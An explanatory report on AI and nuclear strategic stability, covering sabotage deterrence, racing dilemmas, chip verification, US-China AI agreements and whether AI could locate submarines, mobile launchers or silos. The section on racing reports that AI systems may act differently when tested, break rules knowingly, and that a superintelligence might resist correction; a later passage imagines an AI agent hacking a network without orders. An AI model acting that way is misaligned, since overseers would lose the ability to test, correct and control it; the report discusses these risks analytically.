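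A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the difference precise. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of attempting it. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With illustrative values of 0.1 for π, 1,000 for D and 10 for I, the prize would have to be worth 9,100, about nine times the damage from a nuclear war. As the enemy's forces become harder to destroy, π approaches zero and the required prize grows without limit, so waiting is safe. In a race to AGI, however, a state that waits may be dominated and have no equivalent of a second strike. It also suffers if the leader loses control of its AI.

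Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used the nuclear parallel mainly to explain the idea. MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. States would disrupt a threatening project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also has the more modest aim of holding off destabilising projects for some years while governments arrange something better.

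This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM fails to meet the conditions for mutual assured destruction, but it concedes the most important point for stability, that each side may have to attack before it is too late. Such a relationship lacks crisis stability, whatever it is called. The Iranian example adds little support, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Both superpowers in the main scenario have nuclear weapons. The lagging state has a strong motive for sabotage only if it thinks AI will eventually overcome its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it will not, and so sees less reason for extreme measures against a rival's AI. But the lagging state also needs its deterrent to be strong today, to discourage the leader from retaliating with a war. MAIM therefore fits best in a period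 when nuclear deterrence still works but governments have begun to doubt that it will last.

### A 25 per cent estimate

Delaney estimates the probability of the forecast, with China as the lagging state. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose its sovereignty or its great-power status if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to set American AI back by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would give way. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

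He thinks the second step makes strategic sense but would be hard for a government to take. It would be easier if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, because an attack on American data centres would then be one more act in that war. At the third step, he expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, especially if Beijing offered to slow its own programme too.

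These are one analyst's judgements. His total of 25 per cent is the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States then backs down, though he presents it as the chance that AI development slows by at least six months. His second step already includes a delay of that length, so by his own numbers the chance of such a slowdown is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent.

Delaney's calculation also leaves out the outcome Hendrycks and his co-authors most want. If the threat alone persuaded Washington not to race, China would never need to attack, and the calculation would count this as a failure at the second step. Delaney acknowledges that the United States might hold back, at least visibly, if it expected sabotage, but he does not include this possibility in his total. His estimate is therefore a better guide to how often sabotage would succeed than to how often deterrence would.

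### Making AI harder to sabotage

RAND researchers have proposed protecting AI projects instead of leaving them exposed to sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to disperse and harden their data centres, watch each other closely, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it.

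In the lagging state's inequality, this reduces the chance that sabotage works. If protection cuts that chance from 0.5 to 0.25, an attack in the abrupt case prevents an expected loss of 0.175, less than the cost of 0.2, so the state waits. This is deterrence by denial, and unlike MAIM it does not require anyone to threaten a first strike. It is also expensive, and Mueller warns in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that the defender has to pay most of the cost in advance and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

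Mazarr is comfortable with this approach because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. If he is right, a lagging state can tolerate a well-protected rival, but if progress is abrupt, protection leaves the lagging state unable to stop a leader that is no less threatening. The two sides would also need years to harden their data centres, and a government that feared a sudden jump might see the period before the work was finished as its last chance to attack.

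## The view that racing is the danger, and the record of agreements

Threatening sabotage and hardening data centres are ways of managing a race for advanced AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state should want to be in that race, even if it expects to win. They define a state as racing when its main aim in AI is to reach AGI first, which gives it a reason to avoid any rule that would slow its own developers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) extend the argument, warning that a rival could overtake the state that started the race, that the race could lead to war, and that people could lose control of the AI.

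### What racing does to safety

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this does not tell them what goals a system has. A system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, and the newest systems can often tell when they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly. They worry that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and be clever enough to succeed.

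Racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every year, and researchers use that year to learn how to control the next one. If racing doubles the pace, they have six months with each generation. Tests for dangerous abilities also become much less useful, because they depend on a government being willing to stop when it finds a dangerous system, and a racing government is reluctant to stop.

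Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on progress, since researchers need advanced systems to study and may soon use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but they list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and technical work on making systems obey their owners would remove only one. The others are the misuse of obedient AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that adds up to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Preventing these takes laws and negotiations, which AI cannot speed up as much as it speeds up research.

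Leopold Aschenbrenner made a better argument for racing in 2024. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down for safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China will not attack first and that Washington will care enough about safety to slow down. The lead also has to be long enough. Pimpale estimates the American lead at about seven months, so the United States could spend at most that long on safety before China caught up.

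The paper is more hesitant about the risk of war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries might fight anyway. Officials who dismiss superintelligence are also unlikely to fund precautions against losing control of it.

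### The choice between racing and holding back

The table below shows why two states might race even if both would prefer not to. *Against racing to AGI* gives a state a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

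If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first gave joint racing a 2 and then lowered it to 1 to reflect its dangers, but this change alone gives neither state a reason to stop.

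A lower payoff for racing alone would give them one. A state that races can lose control of its own AI even if its rival holds back. Suppose this danger cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A now does better to hold back if B does, getting 3 instead of 2, but should still race if B races. The states could therefore both hold back or both race, depending on how much they trust each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. A should hold back if p is above one half.

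The cut to 2 is only an illustration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner of the race could dominate the loser. At 3, A should race if it has any doubt that B will hold back, and if it has none, the two choices are equally good. They then raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, since cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might ease military tension. A should then hold back if p is above one third. Their conclusion depends more on the benefits of cooperation than on their doubts that the winner could dominate.

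They ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, but governments may disagree about the order too. Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. An official who thinks like that would still rank racing alone first. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone would rank joint racing last, below submission to a rival. If joint racing is worth −1 and racing alone 2, a state should hold back whatever its rival does.

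### Whether China is racing

Joint restraint requires trust, which is easier to justify if China is not already racing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought nobody was racing, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models for anyone to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race.

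This is consistent with the evidence that China is competing in military AI. The Chinese writers in Yuan's survey want faster targeting and better command systems, which an army can pursue without trying to build a superintelligence. But China may yet try to build one, because a government that sees its rival racing has a reason to join in, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

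Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States is racing consistently, because it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. That evidence has since weakened. In mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

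Misperception could start a race that neither government wants. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has argued that Washington and Beijing misread each other's nuclear policies, each seeing its own forces as defensive and the other's as a threat. If they misread each other's AI programmes in the same way, p could fall below one half in both capitals.

### Checking that a rival has held back

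Supporters of racing can accept all of this and still refuse to hold back. They argue that nobody can check whether a rival has stopped, and that a state that holds back alone gets a payoff of 0. In a race for a decisive strategic advantage, that state might never get another chance.

Nuclear arms control has depended heavily on having something to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no such test exists for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, let alone two hostile governments.

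Inspectors could count chips and large data centres instead, which might work for some years. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a ban that relied on counting chips would become harder to enforce every year.

They put more hope in sharing safety research, which requires no inspections. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. It would similarly benefit from helping China keep a superintelligence under control. But methods that make AI more obedient may also make it more useful in weapons, so each government would want to choose carefully what to share.

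### Showing restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States try to convince its adversaries that it would never use a lead in AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". Under this proposal, which is easier than a halt, the United States could keep developing AI. The aim is to protect Americans by giving China less reason to launch a preventive attack.

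The lagging state's calculation from the discussion of sabotage shows how this could work. Attacking meant a loss of 0.2 but prevented an expected loss of 0.35, so the lagging state attacked. That assumed the leader would certainly use a decisive advantage against it. If the lagging state thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance of this, the attack prevents an expected loss of 0.175, and it should wait. In this example, Washington would only need to convince Beijing that there was at least a 43 per cent chance of American restraint.

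Even that could be hard to achieve, because power may change what a country wants. A president who means no harm today may have a more aggressive successor, or may become more aggressive once victory looks easy. Private assurances prove little, because any government can give them. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill does not help much either. Suppose that reaching superintelligence undisturbed is worth 50 to an American government that would leave China alone, and 100 to one that would overthrow the Chinese government. If Washington spends 40 on the gesture, Beijing learns nothing about its intentions, because the aggressive government would spend it even more readily.

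A penalty that Washington would suffer only if it attacked is more convincing. In this example an attack adds 50 to the value of superintelligence, so a penalty of more than 50 would deter even the aggressive government. Breaking a public promise would bring a penalty of this kind by damaging the country's reputation. But voters might forgive their government for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would need a good reputation less.

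Patell and Guest therefore consider material penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This avoids the problem of when to return a deposit, because the United States could use the chips all along. The penalty would still have to be enormous. If AI made the United States several times richer, it might accept losing chips that seem precious today in exchange for world domination. With powerful AI, it might also be able to retake the chips by force, although it would have to strike the host and the adversary at the same moment.

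Another approach is to make an attack impossible. Developers could train their models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Nobody can yet make an AI model refuse reliably. Even if someone could, China would have to believe that the United States had no secret models without this restriction, and that the restricted models would not help build successors without it. Ordinary scientific work by the restricted models might also lead to new weapons.

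Congress could help by making it harder for a president to strike first, but it would need to define carefully which attacks the law covers. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers in combat and be over in a day.

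Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to be enough, but they think several together might reassure an adversary that is unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage. They admit that reassurance is difficult if the adversary is certain that AI can. So the proposal is most useful while governments still doubt that AI could overcome their nuclear deterrents.

### Hardware that proves how chips are used

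Better verification would make these promises easier to believe. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small security processor to every powerful AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, or prevent some uses. A government could then show, for example, that a data centre had followed agreed safety rules when training a model.

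China would not trust a processor designed in America, and it would have some reason not to, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides design the device together, or that each supplies its own processor. In the second case, every chip would carry both processors and lock itself if their outputs did not match, so a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to cheat. They imagine that using two processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of a chip's cost to 10 per cent.

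Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If they examined one in every thousand, and a cheat had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

Inspectors would have a more than 99 per cent chance of noticing if 5,000 chips were altered, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 were. They would probably detect an attempt to train a large model in secret, because it would require many altered chips. They would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, which might be enough to copy an existing model out of the system.

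The arrangement also depends on knowing where the chips are. An international body would have to register factories and data centres, keep track of powerful chips made without the device, and rely on intelligence agencies to look for secret stockpiles. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. If AI advanced rapidly before then, it would arrive too late to reassure anyone.

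Governments can reduce some risks before they can verify limits on weapons. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, aim to prevent misunderstandings through openness and contact, without limiting what either side may build. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology, but that confidence-building measures are available now. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, has argued for them in cyberspace, where weapons are also hard for governments to count. These measures would not stop a state from racing, but they could make a war by mistake less likely.

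### What the nuclear treaties required

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, required them to exchange data, and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases. No agreement on AI includes such limits, data exchanges or inspections. China was never a party to New START, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, so neither the United States nor Russia now has a legal limit on its strategic arsenal.

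New START did not mention AI, but its expiry affects the competition in AI. While the treaty was in force, a government that feared for its second-strike capability could exceed the warhead limit only by breaking or leaving the treaty. Now either country can add warheads to its existing missiles without giving notice, and the other would have to guess why.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which remains in force, forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons and obliges all its members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race. In May 2026 its review conference ended without a consensus document, as the previous two had. The treaty still binds its members, and a consensus document would have carried mainly political weight. But in the year New START expired, almost all the world's governments met for weeks and could not agree on what to do next.

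### What governments have agreed about AI

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was a statement of policy that created no legal duty and no way to verify compliance, and Biden left office two months later. It did not define how much control a human must have, and it left both countries free to use AI to detect attacks, track an enemy's missiles and advise the person who decides.

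The statement was easy to make because neither country seems to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about other nuclear powers. They think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, and the Soviet Dead Hand is a precedent. So the states with the most reason to automate may not have made any such promise.

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the Chinese government's list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included three relevant items:

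- The two countries would hold an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session in November.
- They would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- Their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

These items commit the two governments to talk, open a communication channel and finish negotiating a document, but none limits a weapon or an AI model. The channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network without orders, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not intended an attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, but without the channel it might have to choose a response before hearing any explanation.

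The Chinese list also includes an agreement to build a "relationship of strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese writers used to doubt that strategic stability applied to the two countries, so the phrase is a small change. But it seems to describe good relations in general, and does not mention first strikes or survivable arsenals, which are what American strategists usually mean by the term.

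Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November. A Caixin opinion article published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as scheduled for that month. It proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to the safety cooperation Rendall and colleagues want, but would still not extend them to military AI.

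Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a television interview that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

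AsiaOne reports that Bessent described the agreement in three different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If a general orders a swarm of drones to attack a fleet and the drones choose which ships to hit, the last version allows it because a human launched the operation. The first version forbids it because no human took part in choosing the targets. The two governments have published no text, so each can follow whichever version suits it.

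The agreement also requires little of either side. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it, and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. The two countries have promised some restraint in how they use military AI but have not promised to slow its development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least put the promise in writing.

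## Whether AI can find and destroy a nuclear arsenal

Governments would have less need for promises of restraint if AI could never disarm a nuclear power. Nobody can be sure that it couldn't, but much depends on physics, geography and the price of hardware, which are easier to study than a rival's intentions. The difficulty also varies by weapon. A submarine in the open ocean is extremely hard to find, while a missile silo stays in one place for decades and doesn't rely on concealment to survive.

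### Listening for submarines

Radar waves barely penetrate seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly with sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave.

Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The study estimated that an American sonar towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine there from 1 to 6 kilometres away, and a large seabed array would detect it from 5 to 63 kilometres away. The ranges are wide because conditions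 vary so much. In the deep part of the South China Sea, for example, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

AI might help by combining weak clues, a technique known as sensor fusion. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that software could merge sonar recordings with magnetic readings, satellite radar and intercepted signals, and notice a pattern that human analysts would miss. According to Stefanick, neural networks already classify some underwater sounds better than older software does, but the published systems still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. He found no comprehensive analysis of how well they perform when conditions vary by place or season.

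False alarms are a large part of the problem of finding submarines. Suppose software checks a million patches of ocean every hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one patch out of 100,000. It will produce 240 false alarms a day, when there are perhaps ten real submarines to find. A less sensitive setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Tracking software also tends to join false alarms into convincing tracks of submarines that do not exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, it can lose the real submarine even with unlimited computing power, so a better model cannot always make up for poor data.

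### Magnetism, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is 216 times weaker at six kilometres than at one. Some developers of quantum sensors claim a range of six kilometres. Even if they are right, that is very little in an ocean, and Stefanick points out that decoys would easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

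Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites. A moving submarine disturbs the surface above it, and synthetic aperture radar, which uses a satellite's motion to build detailed images, can sometimes detect the disturbance, even at night and through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran explain the limits of this method. A fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect in its sharpest mode if its operators already knew where to look. When the radar scans a wide area, its images are about ten times coarser. A submarine 100 metres down and moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) makes no detectable waves, and missile submarines on patrol stay deep and slow.

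Lasers could in principle find a stationary submarine. Pimpale writes that some frequencies work down to 200 metres in clear weather. Stefanick calculates that a satellite, travelling at about 7 kilometres a second, must fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times. At one joule a pulse, that requires a two-kilowatt laser. The satellite would also detect any other object of that size. Clouds block the beam, and they cover between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. A fairly weak light at the surface could also blind the satellite, because so little of the laser's light returns from the depths.

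A single sighting also goes out of date quickly. Three hours after a satellite spots a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere within about 2,300 square kilometres. An attacker would need to spot every submarine repeatedly until the strike.

### Following submarines with drones

Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and he wants underwater drones to follow the submarines. Stefanick considers this impractical in the open ocean because drones run out of energy. In one Chinese design study, an American drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about 12 days. Missile submarines stay at sea for months, so each drone would have to hand over to another at a place nobody could know in advance.

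The drones would therefore have to be in place everywhere beforehand, close enough to signal to one another. If they can communicate over 10 kilometres, which Stefanick thinks is too far to remain secret, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 drones at sea, plus those in transit or under repair. AI could make each drone cheaper and better at navigating by itself. But the number of drones needed depends on how far they can signal by sound without being detected, and AI would have much more trouble changing that.

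Attack submarines are a more realistic threat, at least to Russia and China, whose missile submarines mostly patrol near home. Stefanick works through an example that deliberately favours the hunters:

- Five missile submarines patrol five separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each, and the hunters know the boundaries.
- Two attack submarines search each area at 10 kilometres an hour. They detect everything within 10 kilometres and never raise a false alarm.
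- Nobody interferes with them.

Each pair sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour, so it covers its area in about 63 days. But a moving target can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is therefore:

1 − e^(−t/63)

After 63 days, the chance of having found a given submarine is 63 per cent, but the chance of having found all five is only 10 per cent. After about six months, these chances are 95 and 77 per cent. If AI increased the detection range fivefold, to 50 kilometres, it would still take more than five weeks to reach a 77 per cent chance of having found all five.

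The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022. Sending ten after the Russian fleet and ten after the Chinese would occupy 40 per cent of them, just when the Navy might need them around Taiwan. Russia and China could also hunt these submarines with mines, aircraft and active sonar. Russia advertises a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and can travel 1,400 kilometres.

A navy can avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from the moment it leaves port. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy had to do this with Chinese submarines because it could not count on finding them once a crisis began. However, the Chinese navy knows that pursuers must wait outside its ports, so it can concentrate its sensors there.

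Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. His is the best public assessment, but it considers AI mainly as a way to process signals. If AI made research on sensing ten times faster, as in the scenario by Pruet and colleagues, two years could bring 20 years' worth of progress. But faster research would not enlarge the faint waves a submarine makes, and a rival would notice anyone building a sensor network across an ocean. Stefanick's conclusion is most secure for American submarines, which have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. For Chinese submarines, it depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States is willing to commit to hunting them.

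### Hunting launchers on land

Chinese and Russian missile trucks drive between hiding places and can shelter under nets or bridges and in tunnels. AI has a better chance of finding them than of finding submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures for training image-recognition software.

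Darkness and cloud prevent ordinary satellite cameras from keeping watch continuously. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these cameras can see the ground for only about 30 per cent of all hours. Using weather records for 2021, they found that a satellite could have seen four American submarine and bomber bases at the same time for only 64 hours that year.

Radar satellites work in any weather but used to cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now operates small radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each and can show details as small as 25 centimetres.

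The new satellites are much cheaper than the large ones in the 2007 study, but not nearly as much cheaper per square kilometre covered. Each scans about a hundredth of the area that a large one would have covered, so matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion. Adding one large satellite would have cost about $1 billion. Fetter and Sankaran still expect that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage, and companies already launch constellations of this size for communications.

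Software that detects a lorry may still be unable to tell whether it is a missile launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary lorry from the outside. If 200,000 similar lorries are on the roads and software correctly dismisses 99.9 per cent of them, it will still misidentify 200 as launchers. An army can also save its best decoys and disguises for a war, so that the enemy cannot train its software on them beforehand.

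The attacker then has to hit the launcher. A long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target information after launch, for fear that an enemy would interfere. It would have to destroy everywhere the truck might have gone. Suppose the truck sets off at 40 kilometres an hour when the attacker fires, and each warhead destroys any launcher within 2.5 kilometres:

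| Time until impact | Warheads needed if the truck stays on one road | Warheads needed if it can go in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | about 64 |
| 10 minutes | about 3 | about 7 |

The figures for 30 minutes agree with Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of up to a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road and several dozen otherwise. Destroying a hundred launchers would take 6,400 warheads at 64 per launcher, about four times as many as New START allowed either country to deploy, but only about 700 at seven per launcher. Faster weapons, or missiles that can be redirected in flight, could therefore matter as much as better image recognition.

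In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers if China took simple countermeasures. But he also thought the launchers might not survive a nuclear attack, because the American arsenal was so large. China could therefore lose many launchers to an attacker that knew only roughly where they were.

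### Silos and accuracy

Every rival knows where a country's missile silos are. Concrete and steel once protected them well because missiles often landed too far away to destroy them. But according to Pimpale, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found in 2017 that modern missiles are much more accurate than Cold War ones.

Accuracy matters more than explosive power for destroying a missile silo. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows roughly with the cube root of the weapon's yield, so a missile that lands ten times closer needs only about a thousandth of the yield, such as 0.3 kilotons instead of 300. AI might help engineers design better guidance, but the main gains in accuracy came before modern AI, and the attacker does not need AI to find the silo.

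A large number of silos still makes a perfect strike difficult. The United States has 400. If each attacking warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, two warheads per silo leave each silo a 1 per cent chance of surviving. On average four would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 2 per cent chance of destroying all 400. With three warheads per silo that chance rises to 67 per cent, but the strike takes 1,200 warheads.

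Launch on warning also protects missiles in silos. Fetter and Sankaran calculate how much time an American president would have to order a launch after radar confirmed a Russian attack. The president would have 14 minutes if the attack came from an ordinary long-range missile, in the case most favourable to the radar, and two minutes if it came from a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies low enough to stay below the radar's horizon for longer. They think Washington might then rely on satellites alone to confirm an attack. An attacker who hoped to catch missiles in their silos would have to defeat that warning system, and AI might help most with that task.

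### Software flaws and isolated networks

American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI would not help an attacker much against these bunkers. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and the hardest to assess.

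In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence for a practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

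Pimpale thinks that attackers are unlikely to hack launch-on-warning systems outright, even with such models. He expects them to use newly discovered flaws to confuse operators, delay them or make them doubt what they see. A short delay could be enough. If a president has 14 minutes to decide and a false fault report takes up 10 of them, the president may have too little time left to choose a response, even though every missile still works.

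A model like Mythos can attack ordinary software repeatedly until something works. The attacker would also need an insider, a tampered component or a forgotten connection to reach a network that is cut off from the internet. Such a network can still be breached, because people have to install updates and replace parts, but better hacking software solves only part of the attacker's problem. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws, and they have the advantage of testing the real network.

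Technology is making some of these networks tougher. Fetter and Sankaran point out that governments could replace a few large communications and warning satellites with many small ones in low orbit. If SpaceX had 30,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be well above the horizon anywhere on Earth, so shooting down a few would achieve little. However, thousands of satellites that run the same software could all share a flaw, so the change would protect against missiles better than against hackers.

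### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, would add interceptors in orbit to those on land and at sea, and might stop weapons that survived a first strike. The government has not published its design, so the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of its own design based on the president's stated aims. That system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the interceptors in orbit accounting for about 60 per cent. Without them, it would cost $448 billion, as Defense One (2026) reported.

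A constellation of 7,800 space-based interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. If an enemy launched 30 together, at least 20 would get past this layer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), interceptors in low orbit also lose height and burn up within about five years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them.

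These numbers allow a rough check on Pimpale's much lower prices. Four generations of 7,800 interceptors make 31,200, and 60 per cent of $1.2 trillion is $720 billion, so each interceptor costs about $23 million, including its share of development and operation. The system needs 780 interceptors for every missile it can engage at once, or about $18 billion per missile. Pimpale's figure is $2 billion, or $200,000 for each interceptor. A tenfold saving would bring CBO's cost per missile close to his, but that is still far more than a rival would pay for a missile.

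General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects outside estimates of its cost. He told lawmakers that outside analysts take the cost of an old system and "multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may be right that new designs will be cheaper. But he has also said that the interceptors meant to hit missiles soon after launch will not go into production if the military cannot afford them.

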